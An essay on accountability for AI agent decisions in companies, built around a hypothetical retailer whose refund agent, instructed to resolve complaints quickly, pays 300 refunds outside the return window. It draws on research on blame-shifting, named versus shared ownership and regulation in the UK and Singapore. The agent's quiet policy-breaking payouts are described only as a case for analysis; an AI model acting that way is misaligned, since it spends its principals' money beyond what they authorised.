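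Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the *interface boundary*, where users interact and tasks start, from the *accountability boundary*, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are located. The two used to coincide, but they can now be in different places. If a retailer let customers complain through an outside company's AI assistant, the interface boundary would move outside the firm, but the retailer would still have to explain any refunds.

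They expect accountability to move with the work only when outputs are easy to verify and responsibility is easy to transfer. Late refunds are only partly easy to verify. Comparing a purchase date with a return window takes almost no effort, but judging whether a late refund was worth paying to keep a good customer takes knowledge of the customer and the business. The old form performed the date check, and the retailer lost it because nobody had the task of carrying it over, not because it was difficult.

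AI agents also make decisions harder to reconstruct, because the same complaint may lead to different steps on different runs. Hydari and Muzaffar conclude that companies need evidence of both the steps an agent took and its output. Alexander Feick of the cybersecurity company eSentire told ITPro that a company should be able to say who or what initiated an action, what evidence it was based on, which tools the agent used, what the action changed and which checks it passed.

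*Redrawing the AI Map* offers a theory with worked illustrations but doesn't measure how much rule debt companies have. The surveys give some reason to think it is common. In Asana's survey, 26% of organisations let employees create AI agents without management approval, and only 9% reviewed the agents employees had made. In Workato's, business units and individual employees had deployed a third of all agents without IT's oversight. A company that doesn't know how many agents it has will struggle to list its decision rules.

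### Three hundred refunds of $80

Suppose reviewers have been complaining about the retailer's slow replies, so the service department adds a line to the AI agent's instructions telling it to resolve complaints quickly. Over the next 30 days, the agent wrongly pays 300 refunds of $80 each on purchases outside the return window, or ten a day among 1,000 cases. The refunds total $24,000.

The agent issues refunds because they end complaints faster than explaining the returns policy does. Customers don't object to refunds, so finance notices only when it closes the month's accounts. It then asks who decided to spend $24,000.

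| Party | What it did | What it can truthfully reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | Told the agent to resolve complaints quickly | It never told the agent to ignore the return window |
| Finance | Accepted a limit of $200 per refund | It accepted small refunds, not late ones |
| IT | Connected the agent directly to the payment system, bypassing the slow form | It gave the access that service requested, and returns policy is not its job |
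| Risk | Wrote rules to catch fraud | The 300 customers were honest, and none claimed twice |
| Provider | Supplied the AI model | The retailer wrote the instructions and granted the access |

All five replies are true. The departments made decisions about reply times, a payment limit, a software connection and fraud, but none of them decided to pay late refunds. The AI agent made 300 separate decisions, each involving $80. No one made a single decision to pay the $24,000 that finance is asking about, so no record shows who decided to pay it.

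Dennis Thompson described this difficulty as *the problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for what a government does, because many officials contribute to it in many ways. He rejected two easy solutions, since blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they may have had no means of controlling, and blaming the group as a whole excuses every member, including those who could have prevented the harm.

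Thompson argued that individuals stay responsible for their own contributions. He asked whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act or omission, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses someone only if the ignorance was not their fault.

The first of these tests does little to narrow down who owns the decision at the retailer, because any one department could have prevented the loss, which no department could have caused alone. Without the new instruction, the agent would have kept to the policy. If IT had kept the date check, the payments would have failed. Finance could have restricted the agent to purchases inside the window, and the risk team could have set an alert for late refunds.

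What each department knew distinguishes them better. Service knew the returns policy but not that the date check had disappeared along with the form. IT knew that it had bypassed the form but had no reason to consider how an agent told to be quick would treat late claims. If they had shared what they knew, they would have foreseen the loss. Service still has the weakest excuse, because it wrote the instruction, understood refunds, and could have seen what the agent would do by running a few test complaints. This is a reason to name the service manager as owner, but it doesn't clear the other departments.

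The problem of many hands is older than AI, and a retailer without any AI can lose $24,000 through confusion. But an official who drafts one part of a policy normally knows which policy it belongs to. The retailer's departments didn't know they were contributing to a common decision, because they acted weeks apart and for unrelated reasons. A human clerk would probably have made the connection, because a clerk whose boss says to hurry still knows about the return window and would ask before paying ten late refunds in a day.

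### Why the total escapes notice

The retailer presumably has a rule for large sums, so the service manager would need the finance director's signature to spend $24,000 on goodwill payments. The 300 refunds never trigger that rule, because each is less than half of the $200 limit. ITPro similarly notes that each task in a sequence completed by an AI agent may look reasonable in isolation.

A cap on total spending works slowly. Suppose the agent pays an average of 500 refunds a day and the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the daily swings, is the square root of 500, or about 22 refunds, so ten extra refunds are well within an ordinary day's variation.

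Over 30 days the agent would normally pay 15,000 refunds, with a standard deviation of about 122. The 300 extra refunds put the total roughly two and a half standard deviations above average, enough to make an attentive accountant suspicious, but by then the retailer has paid out the $24,000. In practice, sales and holidays make refunds vary more than this, so the signal would be even weaker.

Random checks do better. A manager who reviews 40 of the 960 cases the agent settles each day would expect to find about a dozen of the late refunds during the month. But each one is only an $80 error, and she has to notice that they share a cause.

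A daily count of late refunds would have worked best, because it would have jumped from about zero to ten on the first day. But somebody has to think of counting late refunds before they become a problem, and finance, the department that used to care about them, no longer sees them.

### Senior people and large decisions

Companies normally send expensive decisions up the hierarchy. The drawback is that senior people are further from the customer and know less about the case, though they have more reason to find out when the stakes are high. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's gain from being informed rises in proportion to what is at stake, so a finance director has 300 times as much to gain from looking into a $24,000 decision as from looking into an $80 one.

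She never gets the chance, because nobody brings her a $24,000 decision. She may have approved the agent's mandate, a page or two stating that it will pay refunds of up to $200, but she would have done so before there were any cases to look at. The small sums give her little reason to study it closely.

A single large claim usually reaches the finance director as a summary. Suppose the AI agent summarises a claim for a clerk, the clerk for the service manager, and the manager for the director. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the detail that matters, that detail reaches the director only about 73% of the time. She can ask for the original file, and probably will if the sum is large enough.

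Large decisions also involve more people. Legal, security and compliance staff who would ignore an $80 refund will want a say in a $500,000 settlement. Deloitte observes that decision rights over AI are already spread across business units, technology leaders and governance councils, and that vendors and AI agents make it less clear who decides and who is responsible. The extra reviewers may well improve the decision, but they also give each participant more people to rely on when making it and to blame if it goes wrong.

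Many companies are cautious about giving AI agents consequential powers. In PwC's survey, only 22% would let AI agents carry out cyber defence entirely without human approval, and 46% named accountability and explainability among the barriers to giving them more autonomy there. This caution protects companies better against a single dramatic action than against hundreds of routine ones, because few people think of issuing an $80 refund as a consequential power.

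### Shifting the blame

Owning a decision becomes less attractive as the loss grows. A service manager can admit to a wrong $80 refund with only some embarrassment, but a $24,000 loss may affect her bonus, and a larger one her job. In the Workato survey, nearly a quarter of the IT executives thought they would have to resign or step aside if an AI agent caused a serious public security or compliance incident. More than a third said their company would try to deal with a serious incident quietly, and nearly a quarter said it would publicly blame the AI vendor. These are predictions, and companies may behave better than their executives expect.

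In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested in the laboratory whether delegating a decision protects people from blame. They put participants into groups of four, with one player A, one player B and two players C. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B 9 points each and the two Cs 1 point each. A could also let B choose. Afterwards, one of the Cs could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players.

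A gets 9 points from the unfair split and 5 from the fair one. But if A chooses the unfair split and C takes all 7 points from A, A ends up with 2. If A delegates the choice to B, B chooses the unfair split, and C takes the 7 points from B, then A keeps all 9. B earns as much from the unfair split as A does, so A can reasonably hope that B will choose it.

Delegating the decision spared A much of the punishment. When A chose the unfair split directly, the Cs punished A most. When A delegated and B chose it, they directed most of the punishment at B, although A had made B's choice possible and profited from it just as much. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because they delegated much more often when punishment was possible than in a version of the game without it.

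Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a player's responsibility by how much their move raises the probability of the unfair outcome. This simple measure predicted punishment better than theories in which people punish inequality or unkind intentions.

At the retailer, the measure gives the odd result that whichever department acted last is responsible. The late refunds required both the missing date check and the instruction to be quick. If IT bypassed the form in March and service wrote the instruction in May, the loss became likely only in May, so service is responsible. If the instruction came first, IT is responsible. The players in the experiment knew who had moved last, but the retailer may not be able to find out, because it kept no version history of the agent's instructions. Rule debt therefore also makes it easier for a department to deny its part.

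The experiment isn't a close match for a company with an AI agent. The participants were strangers making one decision for small stakes, whereas colleagues remember who let them down. More importantly, B was a person who could have chosen the fair split and stood to lose points, while an AI agent has no pay to dock.

A later experiment by Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), comes a little closer. Their intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits, yet still received more punishment than when the first player chose directly. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People apparently shift blame to a delegate who seems to choose, even if every option is unfair. It isn't clear whether customers and executives see an AI agent as choosing a refund or just producing one, but after a $24,000 loss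 all four departments have an interest in saying that the agent chose.

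## One named owner or shared ownership

Some people want each AI agent to have a single owner from the business, normally someone in the department whose work the agent does. If the retailer had named one for its refund agent, the finance director would at least have known whom to ask about the $24,000. Others want the departments that use, run and check the agent to own it together, because no one person understands or controls all of it.

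### The case for one name

A named owner always has to answer for what the agent did, whichever department's mistake led to it. She can't reply, as IT could, that the return window was another department's concern.

Naming an owner also makes it more likely that someone will step in. Suppose all four departments notice that refunds look high. Finding out why would cost any one of them $100 of staff time, and if nobody does it, each will lose $500. Every department would rather spend $100 than lose $500, but would like it best if another department did the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the departments reason alike and can't coordinate, then in equilibrium

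probability that nobody acts = (c / v)^(n / (n − 1))

where c is the cost of acting, v is what each loses if nobody acts, and n is the number of departments. With four departments the probability is about 12%, and with two it is 4%. A department that knew it was on its own would always investigate. Naming an owner has the same effect without any threat of punishment, because everyone now expects the same person to act. It works only if acting is worth the owner's while, though, and an owner with no time to spare may let the problem run.

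A named owner also has a reason to fix the cause of a recurring problem. If late refunds count against her every month, she will want to change the agent's instructions. The finance team may care just as much about the money, but it doesn't write the instructions.

### Four kinds of decision

How much an owner has to do depends on the decision. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts decisions by *ambiguity*, meaning how far the data leave the answer open, and by *risk*, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The briefing draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law.

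Each decision also has three components. *Framing* means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. *Acting* means gathering information, weighing options, authorising a step and carrying it out. *Learning* means monitoring the results, making sure someone is accountable for them and updating the system.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Frame | Act | Learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
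| Routine | Low | Low | The company sets rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the risk tolerance, trade-offs and limits | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the AI |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI, as they go along | AI, while people monitor | The individuals or teams using the AI |
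| Strategic | High | High | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Picking groups of customers for a marketing campaign is routine, while upgrading a customer's plan is consequential. Thinking up campaigns is exploratory. Balancing network demand and capacity is strategic, so an AI agent recommends how to manage power use and people decide.

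The retailer would probably have classed an $80 refund as routine, but a loss of $24,000 calls for a risk owner who can change the agent. A company that uses the matrix should therefore rate a month's worth of decisions as well as a single one.

Decisions can also change type. One NZ's marketing teams began by using AI agents to write content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR treats as a shift from exploratory to strategic. Under its scheme, ownership should then pass from the team to an executive, so someone has to notice when the shift happens.

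One NZ gives every AI agent it deploys a named business owner, who is accountable for the agent's outcomes and for what the company learns from them. The owner monitors the agent's performance, tests its accuracy and improves it. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled financial records. A finance leader who knew AI well and worked in the AI and data team developed that agent and looked after it day to day with the engineers.

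MIT CISR says this arrangement reduced coordination work and sped up progress, but gives no figures for either. Part of the account relies on material that One NZ approved, and the briefing describes no company that used a different arrangement. The case still shows how little of the work a named owner has to do personally. The chief financial officer answered for the agent without building or running it, and One NZ's centre of excellence for AI and data owned the underlying technology.

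### Singapore and the UK

Singapore's guidance for companies that deploy AI agents allows more sharing of ownership. The government launched the first edition on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies. One of the four parts of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is about making humans "meaningfully accountable".

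IMDA recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and tying that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A company could follow this advice without naming a person, because it could choose a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't bear consequences, so somebody would still have to answer for it.

The framework also illustrates how a company might divide responsibilities among teams. Senior leaders decide what AI agents may be used for and how problems reach them. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams set protective controls, and users follow the policies and report faults. In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore divides the work in much the same way for a group of AI agents that draft sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and maintains the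 system, and subject specialists approve each draft. But a "use case owner" remains accountable for the responsible use of the whole application and for ensuring that people oversee it properly.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, larger banks, insurers and other financial firms must appoint senior managers who are personally accountable for particular functions, activities or business areas, as DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains. The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, and the PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and insurers. If a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take *reasonable steps* to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

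The regime has no senior manager role specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says attention often falls on whoever runs a company's operations, although many people may be involved. The regulator might therefore treat the head of operations as the owner of a bank's refund agent, whereas One NZ would have looked for an owner in the business.

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) records that firms responding to a consultation on AI thought the regime adequate. In January 2026, however, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to set out by the end of the year what accountability and "level of assurance" the FCA expected from senior managers for harm caused through AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

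On 19 October 2026 the FCA replied with 20 short case studies of good and poor practice instead of new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces them to a promise the FCA made in March in response to the committee. The FCA wants senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to get expert help where they need it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable. One NZ's chief financial officer and embedded finance leader would fit that description well.

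In later guidance on AI agents, the FCA said that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists what firms should be able to show they understand, including how much autonomy a system has and what real-time controls its risks require.

None of this specifies how much checking is enough, so a senior manager can't look up whether reviewing 40 refunds a day counts as a reasonable step. Regulators may also have seen few hard cases so far. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

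### The case for sharing

Under shared ownership, the business typically owns the outcomes, IT owns safe operation, and risk and legal own compliance. At the retailer, the service manager can judge whether a refund will keep a good customer, but she can't tell whether the connection to the payment system is secure. IT can, but doesn't know what consumer law requires. A sole owner would spend much of her time repeating assurances she couldn't check.

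Shared ownership also protects the company from the owner's interests. Fama and Jensen's argument for separating the management of a decision from its control applies here, because quick refunds make the service department look good and cost it nothing. If the service manager alone sets the agent's goals and judges its results, she is assessing her own work. Sharing ownership with finance and risk gives some control to people who don't gain from quick refunds.

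Naming one owner may also make everyone else less watchful. Once it is the owner's job to investigate high refunds, the other three departments have less reason to do so, and the retailer depends on her to notice the problem.

Naming an owner for each AI agent can still leave serious conflicts between agents without an owner. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If the service department owned the first agent and finance owned the second, each agent might do exactly what its owner wanted. If the support agent then promised a refund that the other agent blocked, the customer could complain to both owners, but neither would be at fault.

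When departments share ownership of a decision, each can succeed at its own part and the overall result can still be bad. A chart that gave each department its own part would have recorded success in every row while the retailer lost $24,000. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, which describes how financial firms scatter knowledge of their AI systems across separate functions, accepts that firms should divide responsibilities clearly but adds that the firm must also be able to see the whole. Somebody has to keep track of the whole, and a company that gives one person that task has nearly named an owner.

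Supporters of the two views agree on more than it seems. One NZ has a named owner but also has specialists who own the technology, and PwC Singapore divides the work but keeps one person accountable for the application. They still disagree about who decides when departments conflict, and who is accountable when something goes wrong even though no department made a mistake in its own area. A single owner seems better on both points, because a group can deadlock or leave no one accountable.

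### Does naming a person change behaviour?

People who feel accountable seem to delegate more cautiously. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 between April and June 2025. The product managers readily delegated tasks to AI when they had little accountability for them, but hesitated when they had a lot, as with writing specifications. They also considered whether a task was central to their professional identity and what colleagues would think.

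One product manager had handed a newsletter over to AI and described the AI as "now responsible", while "I am still accountable", because it went out under the manager's name. A responsibility chart also separates responsibility from accountability. Another product manager couldn't trust AI's output without a quick way to check that it was correct. A third thought a colleague had passed on AI-written work without revising it, leaving others to improve it. One person's strong sense of accountability may therefore do little to restrain a colleague.

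Feeling accountable also doesn't always lead to action. Among the product managers who didn't manage other people, 67% were aware of ethical problems with AI tools, such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% regularly took steps to reduce them.

The study has limits as a guide to AI agents. It relies mostly on what employees said about themselves at one company, Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages staff to use them. Only 17% of those invited took the survey. Most of the work also consisted of documents, which a product manager can read before sending, whereas the owner of a refund agent that acts alone can't review a refund before the agent issues it.

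The evidence from the UK regime is larger in scale but not much stronger. In an evaluation the PRA published in December 2020, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and there was no comparable group of firms outside the regime.

In 2026, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The regime had applied for years by then, so having accountable senior managers didn't guarantee that anyone would prepare for a new AI tool. The FCA chose its examples as illustrations, so they can't show how common the problem is.

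Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know, and which cared about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment. People who found out only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had done. On this evidence, a company should name the owner before it switches the AI agent on, because an owner appointed after the $24,000 loss might put more effort into excusing it than understanding it.

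People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (*process*) or for how it turned out (*outcomes*). The duty to take reasonable steps mainly concerns process, while a bonus that falls when refunds exceed the budget concerns outcomes. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the two in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest, and those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process. But those who answered for process shared their knowledge more effectively. People who answered for both had some of each advantage.

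The owner of an AI agent probably also needs to answer for both outcomes and process. The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, but nobody tells the service manager about a wrong refund that pleased the customer. Her outcomes will look better than they are unless she also has to answer for a process that finds errors, such as random checks. Answering only for process could reduce ownership to paperwork, since she might complete every check while refunds continued to be late. The forecasters were also answering for their own judgments, so the results may not fully apply to a manager who answers for an AI agent's.

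### An owner who can't act

The main objection to naming one owner is that she may lack the time or power to prevent the harm, in which case naming her mainly decides in advance who takes the blame. The service manager would need four hours a day to check 40 settled cases, so an owner of three such agents would need twelve hours a day for checks alone. She also could not have restored the missing date check, because IT controlled the connection to the payment system.

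Supporters of named ownership reply that the owner must have the right to change, limit and suspend the system. In MIT CISR's scheme, the risk owner of a consequential decision has clear authority to improve the AI and make other changes. An owner who lacks time can hand the checks to others, as the chief financial officer at One NZ did with daily care of the reconciliation agent. A lack of power is harder to fix, because an owner can have a right on paper and still find it hard to use.

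Suspending the refund agent, for instance, would leave the retailer with enough cases to occupy about a dozen full-time clerks. If the retailer no longer employs those clerks, the owner may let a faulty agent run because stopping it would do more damage that day. The owner's right to suspend the agent is therefore of little use without a fallback. The FCA expects financial firms to keep fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

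The right to change the agent is itself a risk, since the service department's instruction to resolve complaints quickly was one such change. A sensible rule would let the owner tighten the agent's limits or suspend it without asking anyone, but require finance or risk to agree before she loosens those limits. Other departments could also be allowed to suspend it. Shared ownership is most useful for stopping an AI agent, because the company benefits when several people can do so, even if only one of them is accountable for the agent.

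She would also need to hear about changes other people make. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a review, because altering one agent can affect others connected to it. If IT had needed a review before bypassing the refund form, the owner could have asked what would happen to the date check. When an outside provider runs the agent, she depends on the contract for this information. IMDA advises companies to ask for features such as logs of the tools an agent used, and to consider narrowing what the agent does if the provider can't supply them.

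### A comparison that could settle it

No one seems to have fairly compared naming one owner with sharing ownership. Firms that name an owner for every AI agent are probably more careful in other ways, so if they had lower losses, naming owners might explain little of the difference. A company that appoints an owner also often gives that person new authority at the same time, which makes it easy to confuse the effect of the authority with the effect of naming an owner.

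A better comparison would randomly assign ownership of many similar AI agents at several firms. Half the agents would have a single named owner, and half would be owned jointly by a group of departments. The firms would separately randomise whether the owner or group could suspend the agent without permission from above. They would then record how long each fault lasted before someone stopped it, how much it cost, and whether it recurred. They would also need to count how often people suspended agents that were working properly, because an overcautious owner could otherwise appear effective.

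By a common rule of thumb, the study would need about 16 × (s / d)² faults in each group, where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference worth detecting. If the time taken to stop a faulty agent has a standard deviation of ten days, and naming an owner cuts the average by five days, that means about 64 faults in each group. Few companies would have that many or disclose them, but regulators might collect them. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. It could ask firms to state in each report who owned the system and whether that person could have stopped it.

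If having a named owner matters in itself, single owners would stop faults sooner than groups, even when they needed permission to suspend the agent. If the power to suspend the agent matters more, a group that can do so immediately would stop faults sooner than a named owner who has to ask.

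## The view that ownership follows control, and the cases where no one has it

Some people tie ownership to control. They hold that a person owns a decision only as far as they could have understood, shaped or stopped it, because an owner who lacks the power to prevent a harm seems to be an owner in name only. Ownership then comes in degrees, and the people who designed a process may own much more of a decision than the last person to handle the case. Donna Wilczek of Basware told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

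Suppose the retailer had a clerk watching while its AI agent paid the 300 late refunds. His screen showed the customer and amount for each payment, but not the date of purchase.

| | Could understand the late refunds | Could shape them | Could stop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk on shift | No, the screen showed no dates | No | Only by persuading his manager |
| Service manager | Yes, by running a few test complaints | Yes, through the agent's instructions | Yes, if she had the right to suspend the agent |
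| IT | Partly, since it knew that it had bypassed the old form | Yes, by keeping the date check | Yes, by cutting the connection |
| Provider | Only in general, as it never saw the returns policy | Yes, through the model's training | Only by cutting off the whole service |

On this view, the service manager and IT own most of the loss, and the clerk owns almost none of it, although he was the only person watching. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because two people can each have had full power to prevent the same payment, or everyone involved can have had only a little.

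An obvious objection is that the view rewards ignorance. A manager who never opens a report understands less than one who reads them all, and so would own less of the decision. To avoid this, supporters have to count what a person could have found out with reasonable effort as well as what she knew. Much of the disagreement about control is over how much effort is reasonable.

### Blame for the nearest person

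People often blame whoever was closest to an accident, however little control that person had. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes did not help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the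 water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But the managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the gauge that the operators needed. The operators made the wrong decision because other people's choices had left them with the wrong information.

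Elish works from a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so she can't show how often blame falls this way. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who ran it largely escaped blame, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who reported pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found fault with the manufacturer.

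If she is right about the timing, the clerk is fairly safe from blame when finance discovers a gradual loss at the end of the month and can investigate in private. He is at greater risk if a customer posts an absurd refund online during his shift and the retailer wants to name someone responsible by the evening.

### Responding to reasons, and tracing back to a person

It is easier to say that the clerk lacked control than to say what control would have required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets, where many governments agreed that people must stay in control but nobody had explained exactly what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses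 a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They also argue that the person does not have to be close to the action, since a commander who plans an attack carefully may control a weapon that fires hours later.

Their definition has two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly on its test photographs. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

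The retailer could test its refund agent similarly by sending it two complaints that are identical except that one purchase is 20 days old and the other 60. If the agent pays both, it isn't applying the 30-day return window. An angrier version of the first complaint should get the same answer as the original. An agent that pays anyone who complains could have an excellent record for months if nearly everyone complains within 30 days, much as the classifier did well while the wolves stood in snow.

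The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons matter. The service department wanted quick replies, and finance wanted the retailer to enforce the return window. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing between such reasons takes a further moral judgment, and that a system can be under human control and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war controls it, and is guilty for that reason. If the service manager had known about the late refunds and wanted them, the agent would have been tracking her reasons and she would own the whole $24,000. But nobody at the retailer wanted the agent to pay late claims.

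A company can sometimes meet the tracking condition without improving the AI system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't cope safely with cyclists. Similarly, the retailer could send every purchase older than 30 days to a clerk before it reaches the agent.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with a weapon when no one meets the whole condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders know they are responsible but overestimate what it can do.

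The retailer was in nearly the same situation, since IT knew about the bypassed form and the service department knew that it would have to answer for refunds. No one would meet the tracing condition if it required actual understanding, but it also covers a person who was *in a position* to understand. The service manager could have found the fault in an afternoon with a few test complaints, so the loss can be traced to her, even though the agent was not under meaningful human control because it failed to track the retailer's reasons.

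This looser reading seems right for ordinary business, where finding out is usually easy. It also fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that pilots have a duty to check before a flight that their aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If IT had given the service manager no way to test the agent, more responsibility would move to IT.

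### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

In some jobs, workers have to defend an AI system's decisions every day without being able to understand or change them. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used, and sorts those systems into three roles.

| Role of the AI system | Example | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
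| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Flags a possible problem on a medical scan | The doctor | Make the decision and answer for it |
| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan | The AI system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Assigns workers to shifts and stations | The AI system, by default | Comply, or justify doing otherwise |

The mismatch was sharpest in the arbiter role. Five bank employees told customers about decisions that an automated underwriting system had made. One pointed out that customers ask the person in front of them, not the system, why they were refused. A loan officer said he had no idea why only one of two friends in very similar circumstances got a loan. Two branch managers recalled customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought such customers deserved a second look, but they had few ways to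 add that information to the system.

Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*: workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted to an AI system. The asymmetry was milder in the manager role. A recruiting director kept the formal authority to reject the system's recommendation, but anyone who rejected one had to explain it to the team, while nobody had to explain accepting one.

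If ownership follows control, the bank employee owns what she tells the customer but not the refusal itself. She can explain the refusal properly only if the bank gives her the reasons. A clerk at the retailer would be in the same position if he took calls from customers whose refunds the AI agent had refused. He would be more than a spokesman only if the retailer showed him why the agent refused and let him reopen the case. He would then own the decision whether to reopen it, but not the original refusal.

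The study is small, and each role comes mostly from one industry, so the bankers' difficulties may come as much from lending as from the arbiter role. Lee and colleagues, who had reported another part of the same sessions in 2024, did not speak to anyone who had chosen the systems. The systems mostly scored, recommended and scheduled, so the study is better evidence about what happens to workers when authority moves to software than about today's AI agents.

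### Whether the provider or the deployer has the last word

Control over an AI agent is also divided between companies, because the provider can alter or withdraw the model and the deployer decides what to use it for. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks which of them should have the final say over what the agent does.

The case for the provider is that it sees a model's dangerous capabilities first and knows most about how the model fails. Wang takes this case from essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from the company's policy on when a model is safe to release. The case for the deployer is that it authorises the action, builds it into its own work and bears the consequences. When an AI agent is about to send a file to an outside firm, the provider may see only a routine command, while the deployer can find out whether the firm is an approved partner, whether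 the contract allows the transfer and who has to agree to it.

Wang considers several objections to leaving the decision with deployers. One is that some deployers are careless, so a provider's uniform rules might be safer. He replies that such rules can set a minimum but can't settle whether a particular payment fits a company's policy. Providers may also know about faults that deployers can't see, which Wang treats as a reason for providers to disclose more. Many companies would also find it convenient to leave governance to the provider, but regulators, auditors and customers would still ask the deployer to explain what happened. Wang concedes that a company with only low-risk internal uses, running entirely on one provider's systems, might manage for a while with the provider's controls.

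He ends by dividing the authority between the provider, who decides whether to release a dangerous capability, and the deployer, who decides whether a specific action goes ahead. If the capability and the action both carry serious risk, the provider and the deployer must agree.

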